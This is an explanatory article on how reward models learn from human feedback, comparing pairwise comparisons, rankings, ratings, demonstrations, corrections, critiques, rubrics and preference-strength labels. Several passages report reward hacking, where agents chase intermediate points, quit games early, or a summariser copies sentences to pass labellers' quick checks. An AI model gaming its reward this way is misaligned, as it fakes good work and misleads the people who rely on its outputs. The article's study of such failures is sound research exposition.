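# Pairwise comparisons, ratings, demonstrations, corrections and critiques as feedback for reward learning

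## How a system learns a reward from human feedback

Reward learning is a way to give a machine-learning system a goal that nobody knows how to write down. People judge examples of the system's behaviour, a second program learns to predict their judgments, and the system then trains to raise the predicted score. Engineers have applied the method to simulated robots, video games and, above all, language models such as ChatGPT, where it is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning, a system tries something, receives a numerical score, and shifts towards whatever scored higher.

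A reward function gives each trajectory a number for how good it is. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, such as a robot's path across a kitchen. For a language model, it is a prompt with its response. A programmer can write the reward function for chess in one line, with 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, but nobody has found a way to do the same for the quality of a news summary.

### Why designers learn the reward

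ROUGE, a standard automatic measure, counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a reference summary written by a person. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) checked it against human judges at OpenAI. For pairs of summaries from a conventionally trained model, ROUGE gave the higher score to the one the judges preferred about 57% of the time. For summaries from a better model, trained on human feedback, agreement fell to about 50%, no better than chance. As the researchers selected more strongly for high ROUGE scores, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than when they selected with a learned reward.

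A flawed measure does more harm as a training target than as an evaluation tool, because training reinforces any behavior that scores well, including behavior that exploits the flaw. This exploitation is called reward hacking. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) cites agents that gathered intermediate points and never reached the goal, and agents that quit a game early to avoid losing points. It also gives a more serious example, a care robot that injures someone.

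Designers train a network, called a reward model, to estimate the reward function from a limited amount of human feedback. The reward model can then score as many outputs as training requires. A person could in principle score everything the system does, but the labour would be enormous and training would stall until each score arrived. People also find it hard to give such scores consistently, as Kaufmann and colleagues point out.

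### The loop

Stiennon and colleagues trained a language model to summarise Reddit posts. They sampled summaries of each post from several sources, including the current model and the original human-written summaries, and sent pairs to paid labellers, who chose the better one. They used about 64,000 of these choices to train a reward model, which was a language model with an added final layer that outputs a single number. The main model then wrote summaries, the reward model scored each finished summary, and reinforcement learning adjusted the main model to score higher. The team could then collect new choices on the improved model's summaries and repeat the process. Paul Christiano and colleagues had used the same kind of loop in 2017 on Atari games and simulated robots. Judges preferred summaries from a fairly small model trained on this feedback to the human-written ones 61% of the time,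 compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only imitated human summaries.

Collecting feedback and training on it is worth repeating because a reward model is an estimate, and the main model can learn to exploit its errors just as it would exploit a badly written rule. Stiennon and colleagues optimized summarization models more and more strongly against one reward model and asked people to judge the results. The summaries improved at first and then got worse, until people tended to like the higher-scoring summaries less. New feedback on the model's latest outputs helps correct the estimate. The researchers also subtracted a penalty from the reward when the model's outputs strayed far from those of the starting model, because the reward model had not been trained on text like that.

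In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) extended the loop to general instructions, and their method became standard. About 40 contractors first wrote example answers to prompts, and the researchers trained the language model to imitate these answers. The contractors then ranked several of its outputs for each of some 33,000 prompts. The researchers trained a reward model on the rankings, then used reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scored highly.

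Where a program can check an answer, as in much of mathematics and code, developers now often use the result of that check as the reward. They still use human preferences for what a program cannot check, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes as largely a matter of style and of subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. Some developers also skip the separate reward model and adjust the language model directly from pairs of outputs. This technique, called direct preference optimisation, uses the same formula for human choices as the reward model does.

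### Six answers to one draft

A request for feedback is called a query, and it can take several forms. Suppose a newspaper reports that a city council has voted to close the harbour bridge for eight months from March, spend £12 million on repairs, and run a free ferry until the bridge reopens. A language model summarises the report in draft A: "The council will close the harbour bridge for eighteen months. Repairs will cost £12 million." The draft gets the length of the closure wrong and omits the ferry. An editor might give the following feedback.

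| Feedback | Definition | What the editor gives |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | A judgment of which of two outputs is better | Reads draft B, "The harbour bridge will close in March for eight months of repairs," and picks B over A |
| Ranking | An ordering of three or more outputs from best to worst | Reads draft C as well, "The council discussed the harbour bridge," and answers B, A, C |
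| Rating | A score for a single output on a fixed scale | Gives A 2 out of 5 |
| Demonstration | An example of the wanted behaviour, produced by a person | Writes a new summary: "The harbour bridge will close for eight months from March for £12 million of repairs. A free ferry will run until it reopens." |
| Correction | A person's change to an output the system produced; for text, an edit | Changes "eighteen" to "eight" in A and leaves the rest |
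| Critique | A statement in words of what is good or bad in an output | "The closure is eight months, not eighteen, and the ferry is missing." |

Another editor might well rank C, which is true but uninformative, above A, which is informative but wrong. An editor who compares A with B can also give a preference strength, such as whether B is slightly better or much better.

Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, separate feedback that can be interpreted on its own, such as a rating or a demonstration, from feedback that relates one output to another. A comparison or ranking relates a draft to other drafts, and a correction relates it to the draft before the edit. Terms vary across this literature, and "critique" varies the most. Kaufmann and colleagues use it mostly for a bare mark of good or bad, and Metz and colleagues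 use it for a score. Here it always means a comment in words.

A project can collect several kinds of feedback at once. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, had the same annotator choose between two summaries of each Reddit post, describe the most important shortcoming of a third, and write an ideal summary. Stiennon and colleagues had labellers make small edits that improved a summary, and used these corrections to test their reward models. The larger model scored the edited version higher 83% of the time, and a separate group of people preferred it 84% of the time.

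A reward model outputs numbers, so each kind of feedback has to be converted into something a formula can compare with a number. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2023) describe the usual conversions in their paper on *RLHF-Blender*, a software tool for such experiments. A rating is already a number to predict. A correction becomes a comparison in which the corrected version wins, and a ranking of three drafts becomes three pairwise comparisons. A demonstration can receive the highest available reward, or the system can imitate it directly without using the reward model. Critiques are the hardest to convert. One simple method uses a classifier to mark each comment as negative, neutral or positive, which would reduce the editor's remark about the bridge to −1 and discard the information about the ferry.

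Most of this feedback therefore becomes either a pair of outputs with one marked as better or a single output with a score, and the method for fitting a reward model differs between the two.

### Fitting to comparisons: the Bradley–Terry model

The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the usual formula for pairs in 1952. It assumes that each output has a hidden reward, and that the chance of a person preferring one output rises with its lead in reward over the other. Write r(A) and r(B) for the two rewards. Then

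P(person prefers B to A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(B) − r(A)

and e is the constant 2.718. If B leads by 1, then e^(−1) is 0.368, and 1/1.368 comes to 0.73. A lead of 1 therefore means a 73% chance that the person prefers B, and a 27% chance that the person prefers A in spite of its lower reward. The formula has room for mistakes and for differences of taste.

Training runs the formula backwards. The rewards are unknown and the choices are known, so the computer looks for rewards that would have made the observed choices likely. For each pair it calculates a loss, a number that training tries to make small:

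loss = −ln P(the choice the person made)

This is the cross-entropy loss. The logarithm comes from maximum likelihood. The probability of a dataset is the product of the probabilities of its separate choices, and taking the logarithm turns that product into a sum.

| Lead of B over A | Chance that a person prefers B | Loss if the person picks B | Loss if the person picks A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
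| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |

The loss is far larger for a confident error than for a hesitant one. The adjustment to the model is also larger, because its strength equals one minus the probability the model gave to the person's choice. If the reward model scores B 1 point above A and the editor picks B, the adjustment widens that gap with strength 0.27. If the editor picks A, the adjustment narrows it with strength 0.73. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, identifies the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

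When people say only which of two drafts is better, the size of the lead has to be inferred from how often they disagree. If 100 editors compare the two drafts and 73 choose B, the average loss is smallest at a lead of almost exactly 1. If all 100 choose B, the loss keeps falling however large the lead grows, so we can tell from the answers which draft is better but not by how much. Kaufmann and colleagues draw the odd but correct conclusion that an unreliable judge can sometimes reveal more about the reward than a perfectly reliable one. With only one answer per pair, a reward model has to infer the size of the lead from other, similar pairs.

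### Fitting to scores: regression

Ratings allow a more direct method. The reward model predicts the score that a person gave, and the loss is the square of the error:

loss = (predicted score − given score)²

If the model predicts 3.5 for draft A and the editor gave it 2, the loss is 1.5², or 2.25. A prediction of 2.5 would reduce the loss to 0.25. When several people rate the same draft, predicting the average of their scores minimizes the total loss. Scores of 2, 2 and 2 lead to the same prediction as scores of 1, 1 and 4, so the prediction doesn't show whether the raters disagreed.

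Fitting a reward directly to ratings assumes that the step from 1 to 2 counts for as much as the step from 4 to 5, and that one rater's 3 counts for as much as another's. The advantage is that each output can be labeled without comparing it to another. Ratings were used early in this line of work. Stiennon and colleagues report that Florian Böhm and co-authors learned a reward in 2019 from people's ratings of 2,500 news summaries, and that using it produced better summaries than using ROUGE as the reward.

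Developers can collect feedback in one form and train on it in another. Lambert describes a common shortcut in which developers collect ratings, take the highest-rated response to each prompt, pair it with a randomly chosen lower-rated one, and train on the pairs. This discards the scores and keeps only which response in each pair was rated higher.

### The missing zero

The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the difference between two rewards. If draft A has a reward of 0 and draft B has a reward of 1, the chance that a person prefers B is 73%. The chance is the same if the rewards are 10 and 11, so no number of comparisons between A and B can show which pair of rewards is right.

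With language models the gap is wider, because people nearly always compare responses to the same prompt. One could add 10 to the reward of every summary of the bridge article, subtract 5 from every summary of an article about football, and predict every recorded choice just as well as before. *From Approximation to Emergence* shows that the zero point is arbitrary for each prompt separately. A trained network will still give a reward to both a bridge summary and a football summary, but the comparisons do not determine which should be higher. *ResponseRank* (2025), which presents a method for learning preference strength, makes the more general point that learned rewards are comparable only between items linked by similar training comparisons.

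Statisticians set the zero point for rewards by convention. The two common choices, according to *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), are to make all the rewards sum to zero or to fix one reference item at zero. Stiennon and colleagues similarly shifted their reward model's outputs so that the human-written summaries averaged zero. This makes the numbers easier to read across the whole dataset, but it does not set a zero point for each post.

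Pairwise comparisons show which response is better, but not how good either one is. This is harmless for much of training, because adding a constant to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change which response is best. It matters when someone wants to know whether a response is any good. The winner of a comparison may be only the less bad of two failures, and Lambert notes that the chosen answer in such data is often not correct. A rating of 2 out of 5 does indicate how good a response is, to the extent that the rater uses the scale as its designer intended. Because comparisons don't set an absolute level, a raw score from a reward model trained on them means little by itself. Researchers instead test such a model by how often it picks the same winner as people do on pairs it has not seen. On news summaries, Stiennon and colleagues' larger model matched the labellers' choices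 66.5% of the time, and the labellers matched one another 66.9% of the time.

### Four positions on what to ask for

Pairwise comparisons remain the usual choice even though they leave the reward's zero point undetermined. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this to their simplicity and their natural fit with probabilistic models of choice. Researchers hold four positions on whether these reasons are sufficient.

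Defenders of pairwise comparisons argue that people can say which of two outputs is better more easily and reliably than they can give any other kind of feedback. Advocates of ratings and preference strength argue that a choice alone leaves out how good an output is, or how much better it is than the other, and that people can provide this information if asked. Those who favour demonstrations, corrections and critiques argue that people convey far more by showing or explaining what they want than by only giving a verdict. Proponents of reward-rational choice view every kind of feedback as an approximately reward-maximising choice from a set of options, which they say lets a single reward model learn from all kinds together.

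## The case for pairwise comparisons

Defenders of pairwise comparisons start from the fact that people can often recognise good behaviour they could not produce. Few people could control a one-legged robot's joints well enough to make it do a backflip, but anyone who watches two attempts can say which came closer. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert gives an example from writing, showing two chatbots' poems about an optimistic goldfish and asking which is better. Many people who would struggle to write either poem could answer.

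Kaufmann and colleagues point out that a system that learns from demonstrations also struggles to do better than the person it learns from, and that people often don't act the way they would want a machine to act. Someone who drives fast may well want a cautious self-driving car. When shown two drives, that person can pick the cautious one without having to drive that way.

Rating a draft takes no skill at the task, but each rater needs a private scale. To give draft A of the bridge summary 2 out of 5, an editor has to decide what a 2 means, apply that definition consistently a hundred drafts later, and hope that other editors chose the same one. In a comparison, the editor uses the other draft as the standard instead. Raters also tend to score against an unstated baseline, which is how the system usually behaves, so the meaning of a 3 can drift as the system improves. A comparison makes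 the baseline explicit, and Kaufmann and colleagues note that this lets the designer control it.

Pairwise comparisons are also practical, because choosing takes seconds and requires no expertise. This matters when a system may train on thousands of hours of experience. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) set out to show that short, cheap answers from ordinary people would be enough to train such a system.

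### Robots and video games

The researchers, from OpenAI and DeepMind, showed people two clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, each 1 to 2 seconds long. They asked them to pick the clip in which "better things happen", judging only by what was on the screen. People answered with the arrow keys: left or right to pick a clip, up for a tie, and down for "can't tell". A tie counted as half a vote for each clip, and the researchers threw out the pairs people could not judge. People took 3 to 5 seconds on average to answer.

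To fit the reward model, Christiano and colleagues added up the predicted reward at every step of each clip and put the two totals into the Bradley–Terry formula. They compare the result to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings estimates the chance that one player beats the other. People sometimes press the wrong key even on easy questions, but the formula alone implies that they almost never err when the gap is large. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that one answer in ten is random, which keeps the predicted chance of any choice between 5% and 95%.

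They also tried to avoid wasting questions by training several reward models at once, usually three, and asking people about the pairs of clips on which the models' predictions disagreed most. The method was rough, and on some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random.

| Task | Comparisons | Who answered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 per task | Contractors, with a researcher on two tasks | Close to training on the true reward |
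| Seven Atari games | 5,500 per game | Contractors | Substantial learning on most games, with wide variation |
| Backflips by a one-legged robot | 900 | The researchers | The robot flips, lands upright and repeats |
| Moving forward on one leg, by a robot with more than one | 800 | The researchers | Learned in under an hour of answers |
| Keeping level with other cars in the game *Enduro* | About 1,300 | The researchers | Level for much of the time, with confusion when the scenery changes |

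The standard robot tasks and Atari games already had reward functions. The team hid these from the learner and used them afterwards to check its performance. They could also use them to have a computer answer the questions perfectly, by always picking the clip with the higher true reward. On the robot tasks, human answers ranged from half as useful as computed ones to equally useful. On one task, a four-legged robot called Ant, human answers worked better than computed ones, apparently because people had been instructed to favour a robot that was standing upright, which turned out to be a useful hint for learning to walk.

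Atari games were harder. In *Enduro*, a racing game, people gave credit for any progress towards overtaking a car, and the learner beat a standard algorithm that trained on the real score. In *Qbert*, the learner never got past the first level when it trained on human comparisons. Christiano and colleagues suspect that short clips of *Qbert* are confusing to watch.

The backflip is better evidence for the central argument, because nobody had a reward function for it and it is unclear how to write one. It took 900 answers and less than an hour. But the researchers gave those answers themselves, so the backflip supports the claim about recognition, and only the other experiments test the claim about non-experts. The contractors in those experiments knew nothing about the algorithm, but they had a guide. For the one-legged robot, it told them to prefer whichever clip moved the robot's centre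 further to the right, and to break near-ties by height. For Atari, they first played the game for five minutes. The contractors showed that non-experts can apply a goal that somebody has explained to them, which is most of what an employer of labellers needs.

Training with pairwise comparisons was cheap. Christiano and colleagues estimated that about 5,000 Atari comparisons took roughly five hours of labour, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing cost about $25. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the learner did. Because labour and computing already cost about the same, the researchers saw diminishing returns in reducing the number of comparisons further.

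Clip length had a lot to do with this. Single frames worked badly and would have needed many more comparisons to match the results from clips. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what they were looking at. Beyond a certain length, the time to answer grew roughly linearly with clip length, and the researchers aimed for the shortest clip past that point. Earlier work by Riad Akrour and co-authors had asked people to compare whole trajectories. Christiano's team collected about a hundred times as many comparisons using less than ten times as much human time.

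The team also had to keep collecting answers while the learner trained. When they collected them all at the start, the reward model captured only part of the goal. In *Pong*, the learner sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it repeated the same rally endlessly.

### Scores against comparisons

Christiano and colleagues say they asked for comparisons mainly because they had found that people give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. They report no measurement of this. They did test whether a reward model learns better from comparisons or from scores, but that test involved no people.

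In one version of the test, the computer picked the clip with the higher true reward from each pair. In the other, it provided the true total reward for a single clip, and the reward model learned to predict that number by minimising the squared error. On the robot tasks, with 700 answers in each case, comparisons worked much better. On Atari, with 5,500, the two formats often gave quite different results on the same game, but neither was consistently better.

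An exact score contains more information than a comparison, but the researchers' explanation for the robot result is that the totals varied enormously in size, which makes them hard to fit. Suppose that one clip has a total of 2 and another a total of 200. Being 10% out on the larger total adds 400 to the squared error, while missing the smaller one altogether adds only 4, so training mainly reduces errors on the large totals. A comparison records only which clip is better, so it is the same whether the gap is 2 or 200. Comparisons lost this advantage in the Atari games because the researchers had cut every reward down to little more than its sign, which removed the differences in scale.

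So the test shows which kind of label is easier to fit when both are perfect, but not which kind people give more reliably. It may not even show that human ratings are harder to fit, since scores from 1 to 5 can't vary enormously in size and in that respect are more like the rewards in the Atari case than those in the robot one.

Later work that adopted the method nevertheless repeated the claim about consistency. In a footnote to *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) explain that people in their early experiments found it hard to make fine distinctions consistently when asked for an absolute number, and that comparisons were almost as useful as numbers in artificial tests. They give no figures either. A year later, Stiennon and colleagues support the same choice by citing a 2019 paper by Margaret Li, Jason Weston and Stephen Roller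 on evaluating chatbots. Paul Christiano is an author of all the OpenAI papers in this line, from the robot work to the instruction-following models of 2022. The default spread through one circle of researchers who had tried both formats and trusted their own observations. They may well have been right, but they gave most weight to the reason with the least published evidence.

### From clips to text

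Text changes the economics, because a person has to read it. Ziegler and colleagues brought the method to GPT-2, an early language model, and asked people to pick the best of four outputs instead of the better of two. Somebody who has read a long Reddit post in order to judge two summaries can judge four for little extra effort. The formula stretches to fit:

P(person picks B) = e^(r(B)) / (e^(r(A)) + e^(r(B)) + e^(r(C)) + e^(r(D)))

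With only two options this is the Bradley–Terry formula again.

Learning from comparisons worked with very little data for simple matters of style. The task was to continue passages from books in a cheerful or vividly descriptive way. After training on 5,000 choices between continuations, the model produced output that people preferred to the original model's 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for description. A model trained on 20,000 choices was no better.

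The model did less well at summarising. After 60,000 choices it had become what the researchers called a "smart copier", which skipped the preamble and copied whole sentences from the source. The labellers preferred the result even to summaries written by people. The researchers suspected that some labellers were looking for copied sentences as a quick test of accuracy. If so, the model had learned to pass that test. This is a weakness in the argument from speed, because quick answers tend to reflect whatever people can check quickly.

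Stiennon and colleagues, an overlapping team, blamed the gap between what they wanted and what the labellers were judging, and tried to close it. They gave labellers paid training that showed which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The team kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough, answered questions in a shared chat room, held office hours, and dismissed the weakest performers. Before seeing the original post or comparing two summaries, labellers wrote down what each summary seemed to mean, which revealed ambiguities that a reader who knew the story would miss.

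All this took thousands of hours of labelling. Even if the total was only 2,000 hours, each comparison took nearly two minutes on average, compared with 3 to 5 seconds for the robot clips. The labellers still had no expertise beyond the task itself, but they now needed training and supervision.

The extra effort seems to have produced better summaries. When labellers scored the summaries out of 7, the larger model trained on feedback got full marks 45% of the time, against 23% for the human-written summaries and 20% for a model of the same size trained only to imitate such summaries. The feedback models wrote longer summaries, and Stiennon and colleagues calculate that this accounts for about a third of the larger model's lead over the imitation model. With length corrected for, people still preferred the larger feedback model's summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time.

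The experiment was not a fair test of comparisons against demonstrations. The imitating model learned from summaries that Reddit users had quickly written for their own posts, while the feedback model also learned from thousands of hours of careful paid work. A fair test would have spent the same hours on writing excellent summaries. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge this and say they left the test out because it was prohibitively expensive. They argue for comparisons mainly because they expect the method to carry over better to tasks where a good demonstration takes great skill or a long time.

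Labellers also marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better. Training used only which summary won, and advocates of using preference strength consider that a waste of the confidence ratings.

### Demonstrations first, then rankings

Ouyang and colleagues turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions, by using demonstrations on about 13,000 prompts and then rankings. The final round of reinforcement learning used another 31,000 prompts that needed no human answers.

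Demonstrations come first because a comparison can only choose among outputs that the model already produces, and the original GPT-3 often produced nothing worth choosing. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, for example, it wrote about the true flavour of the awakened mind. Demonstrations get the model to attempt the task, and comparisons can then separate the better attempts from the worse.

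Labellers liked the original GPT-3 least. It did better with a few worked examples in the prompt, better again after training to imitate demonstrations, and best after further training on the rankings. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT to the original GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the original with 175 billion. Every model trained on rankings had first learned from demonstrations, so the experiment shows what comparisons add to demonstrations, but not that comparisons would be enough on their own.

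The InstructGPT study offers some support for the idea that comparisons avoid the problem of people using rating scales differently. Ouyang and colleagues divided their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on the choices of four, and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the held-out group's choices 69.6% of the time, only a little below the 72.4% for people in the training groups. Choices from different people can evidently be combined quite well, but the combined data also reflects habits that labellers share. InstructGPT hedged too much on simple questions, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this was because they had told labellers to reward humility about uncertain facts.

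### How a ranking becomes pairs

Each contractor saw between four and nine responses to a prompt and put them in order. The researchers then split each ranking into pairs, just as the editor's ranking of the bridge drafts, B, A, C, splits into B over A, B over C and A over C. In general, each of K responses can meet K − 1 others, and since this counts every pair twice,

number of pairs = K(K − 1) / 2

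Four responses give 6 pairs, and nine give 36. It looks like a bargain, since one sitting produces dozens of comparisons.

But the 36 pairs give less information than 36 independent answers would, because some of them follow from others. If the editor ranks B above A and A above C, then B must rank above C. The six pairs from four responses could have 2⁶ = 64 sets of answers if they were independent, but there are only 24 ways to rank the responses. For nine responses, 36 independent answers could come out in about 69 billion ways, but there are only 362,880 rankings. One mistake can also affect several pairs. If the editor misreads the best of nine responses and puts it last, eight pairs are wrong, whereas eight people answering eight separate questions would be unlikely to all make the same mistake.

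Ouyang and colleagues at first shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, as though each were independent evidence. The reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data, meaning that it fitted the peculiarities of the training examples and got worse at predicting new choices. Each response in a ranking of K responses could appear in K − 1 pairs, so a response from a ranking of nine could influence the model eight times.

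The remedy was to group all the pairs from one prompt and update the model once, using their average loss. Averaging also stops a ranking of nine responses from counting six times as much as a ranking of four. The overfitting stopped, and the model became much better at predicting choices it had not seen. Training also took less computation, because the network could score each response once and use that score in every pair. Nine responses needed nine passes, while handling the pairs separately would have taken at least 36.

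However, Ouyang and colleagues say that comparisons are not necessarily the most efficient signal, and they suggest trying edits and written critiques.

### Where developers use comparisons now

Comparisons are still the usual choice where quality is a matter of preference. Lambert calls preference data the engine of this kind of training and thinks it would be hard to replace. But people no longer do all the comparing. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) assembled 40 million preference pairs, far more than people could label. Human annotators carefully checked a small part, using search engines and running code where necessary. AI models then labelled many more pairs, using similar human-labelled examples as a guide. The last stage filtered tens of millions of pairs with no human involvement.

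The resulting reward models used only the Bradley–Terry formula, and the largest beat every other open reward model on seven benchmarks. Liu and colleagues credit the quality of the data as much as the amount. They chose not to use scores, although they grant that scoring single responses had proved more effective elsewhere, because they saw no practical way to hold human annotators and AI models to one standard. Their reasoning extends to AI models the older argument that each person rates on their own scale.

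In mathematics and code, automatic checks now provide much of the feedback, though *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that they don't determine what else to reward, such as style or the length of the reasoning.

The more serious rival on open-ended tasks is the rubric, a written list of criteria for a good response. For the bridge summary, the criteria might be that the draft gives the length of the closure as eight months and mentions the ferry. An AI judge checks a response against each item, and the results add up to a score. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) proposes rubrics as a replacement for reward models trained on preferences, arguing that such models tend to rely on superficial features. People can also inspect the criteria in a rubric, which a record of pairwise choices leaves unstated. But the score depends heavily on the AI judge. Rubrics have also spread to tasks where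 programs could do some of the checking. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes work on complex instructions in which criteria written by experts replaced programmed checks.

Developers still have to decide what goes into a rubric, and the three systems below use pairwise comparisons to test whether a rubric is good. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) starts from pairs with a known winner, has an AI model draft five candidate rubrics for each pair, and accepts a rubric only if a separate check using it picks the same winner. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trains a model to write rubrics for research reports, and rewards it when a rubric scores the report people preferred above the one they rejected. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM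 Post-Training* (2026) uses preference pairs to train both the model that writes the rubric and the model that applies it.

Pairwise comparisons are also used in some places where AI judges have replaced human ones. According to *Open Rubric System* (2026), an AI judge that scores each response alone has trouble telling good responses apart, and the model in training can learn to game its scores. The paper proposes having the judge compare two responses under written criteria instead. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) trains a model on creative writing with pairwise rewards and no human preference data. It relies on the fact that judging a piece of writing is easier than producing one, which is the same argument as the one about backflips, but with an AI model as the judge. When the researchers tested the result by asking people to compare the two models' writing, people preferred the trained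 model's to the original's 70.5% of the time.

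## The case for ratings and preference strength

Suppose one change to a chatbot removes a spelling mistake from an answer about holidays, and another removes a dangerous error from an answer about medicine. Anyone comparing the old and new answers will prefer the new one in both cases. The training data then contain two wins but don't show that one matters far more than the other.

In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) base their case for asking about preference strength on an example like this. Two models give different answers to three prompts. On one prompt, the first model fixes a critical medical error, an improvement worth 100 on some common scale. The second model is better by 0.2 on each of the other two. The second model wins two of the three comparisons, although the first is much better overall. Economists use "ordinal" for information about which option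 is better and "cardinal" for information about how much better it is.

### The two-prompt proof

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method can always find the model its developer would like best if it learns only from which of two responses to the same prompt is better. The result covers RLHF, direct preference optimisation and their variants, and holds for any amount of data.

The proof needs only two prompts. Suppose one asks for a summary of the bridge report and the other for a summary of a football match. Model P gets the length of the bridge closure right but the final score wrong, and model Q does the reverse. A city editor and a sports editor agree that P wrote the better bridge summary and Q the better football summary, but the city editor cares more about the bridge and the sports editor cares more about the match.

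| | Value of the correct closure | Value of the correct score | Model preferred overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| City editor | 10 | 2 | P |
| Sports editor | 2 | 10 | Q |

Both editors give the same two answers when we ask them to compare the summaries, so a training method receives the same data for both and has to return the same model. If it returns P, it fails the sports editor, and if it returns Q, it fails the city editor. More comparisons would not help, because both editors would answer those the same way too.

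Whitfill and Slocum's theorem concerns a single developer, not an average of different people's tastes. The second editor illustrates that a developer with the opposite priorities would have left the same record.

The problem arises only when training has to trade a better answer to one prompt for a worse answer to another. If a third model got both facts right, both editors would choose it, and comparisons would be enough to identify it. But a network has limited capacity, and training usually penalises it for moving far from its starting point, so it can't improve every answer at once. Whitfill and Slocum tracked the loss on 100 test examples during a run of direct preference optimisation. The average loss fell, but for 27% of the examples it ended higher than it began. A higher loss doesn't always mean a worse answer, so this is indirect evidence that training worsens some answers while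 improving others.

The theory also shows that it is harmless here for comparison data to leave the zero point of each prompt's rewards unknown. Leaving the relative scale unknown can do harm, because rescaling the rewards on one prompt relative to those on another can change which model is best overall.

### Asking what an improvement is worth

Ratings would capture some of the preference strength that comparisons leave out. Correcting the spelling might raise an answer from 4 to 5, while correcting the medical error might raise one from 1 to 5. But a wrong answer to a quiz question may also get a 1, because raters tend to judge how well a response does its task, regardless of how much the task matters. Whitfill and Slocum add that a 5 on such a scale isn't five times as good as a 1.

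Whitfill and Slocum's solution is to have labellers rank two responses and state the most they would pay to get the better one instead of the worse one. Economists call this amount willingness to pay. Five dollars is worth five times as much as one dollar, whatever the prompt, and people already know how to use the scale. For some of the labels, Whitfill and Slocum instead set the value of one reference improvement at 1 and asked labellers to value other improvements relative to it.

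If w is what a person would pay to replace draft A with draft B, the reward model minimises

loss = (r(B) − r(A) − w)²

This applies the squared error used for ratings to the difference between two drafts' rewards. If an editor would pay £5 to replace draft A with draft B, the loss is smallest when B's reward is exactly 5 higher than A's, whereas the Bradley–Terry loss would keep falling as the difference grew.

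Whitfill and Slocum prove that, with enough of these labels to cover every prompt and response, the model with the highest average reward is always the one the developer most prefers. The proof assumes that people report their values accurately and that an extra pound is always worth the same to them. The researchers also adapted direct preference optimisation to use the same squared error, and used this version in their experiments because it takes less computing.

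The researchers collected more than 25,000 judgments from five labellers, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers experienced in this work. The labellers reported that giving an amount made each judgment take about 6–10% longer. The researchers divided each person's amounts by their standard deviation so that labellers who gave larger amounts would not count for more.

The labellers stated amounts but did not pay them. Whitfill and Slocum cite economics research which found that the amounts people state are not very different from what they actually pay. It is less clear that people can put a price on a better answer to a stranger's question. Labellers agreed about 67% of the time on a small set of examples that several of them judged. A later section discusses whether people are less consistent with numbers than with choices.

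To check the labels, the researchers tested how well a trained model could predict amounts it had not seen. Training on amounts gave a squared error 56% smaller than training on choices alone. A model trained on amounts should be better at predicting them, so the result shows little more than that the labels aren't pure noise.

### What the amounts added

Whitfill and Slocum compared training on choices with training on amounts in three experiments.

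| Measure | Source of the labels | Choices only | With amounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the model the labeller prefers overall | People | 83.3% | 90.3% |
| Average reward of a trained chatbot | A reward model | Baseline | 50% higher |
| Favours the better response in unseen pairs | People | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, with each pair weighted by its amount | People | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts | People | 3.8% | 5.9% |

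The experiment on picking a model follows the theorem closely. Labellers saw two models that differed on only three prompts. For each prompt, they said which response they preferred and by how much, and then they said which model they preferred overall. The two training methods disagreed in only 48 of 401 cases. In those cases, the method that used preference strength picked an acceptable model 92% of the time, compared with 33% for the method that used only choices. So counting wins usually gives the right answer, and preference strength helps a great deal when it doesn't. However, the researchers had piloted several versions of this experiment and expanded the one that looked promising, so the result probably overstates the benefit.

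The most impressive gain came from labels produced by a reward model instead of people. The model scored pairs of responses, and one chatbot trained on the exact gap between the two scores while another trained only on which score was higher. When the same reward model graded the results, the first chatbot did better after 2,000 steps than the second did after more than 14,000. This shows how valuable preference strength would be if people could report it without error.

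With human labels, the gains were much smaller. Both methods favoured the better response in barely more than half of the unseen pairs, which is close to guessing. The method that used amounts did better on the pairs with high amounts, as it should. As the researchers intended, it also did better on pairs that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an AI model, judged to differ in substance (47.2% against 44.8%) and worse on pairs judged to differ in style (55.6% against 66.7%).

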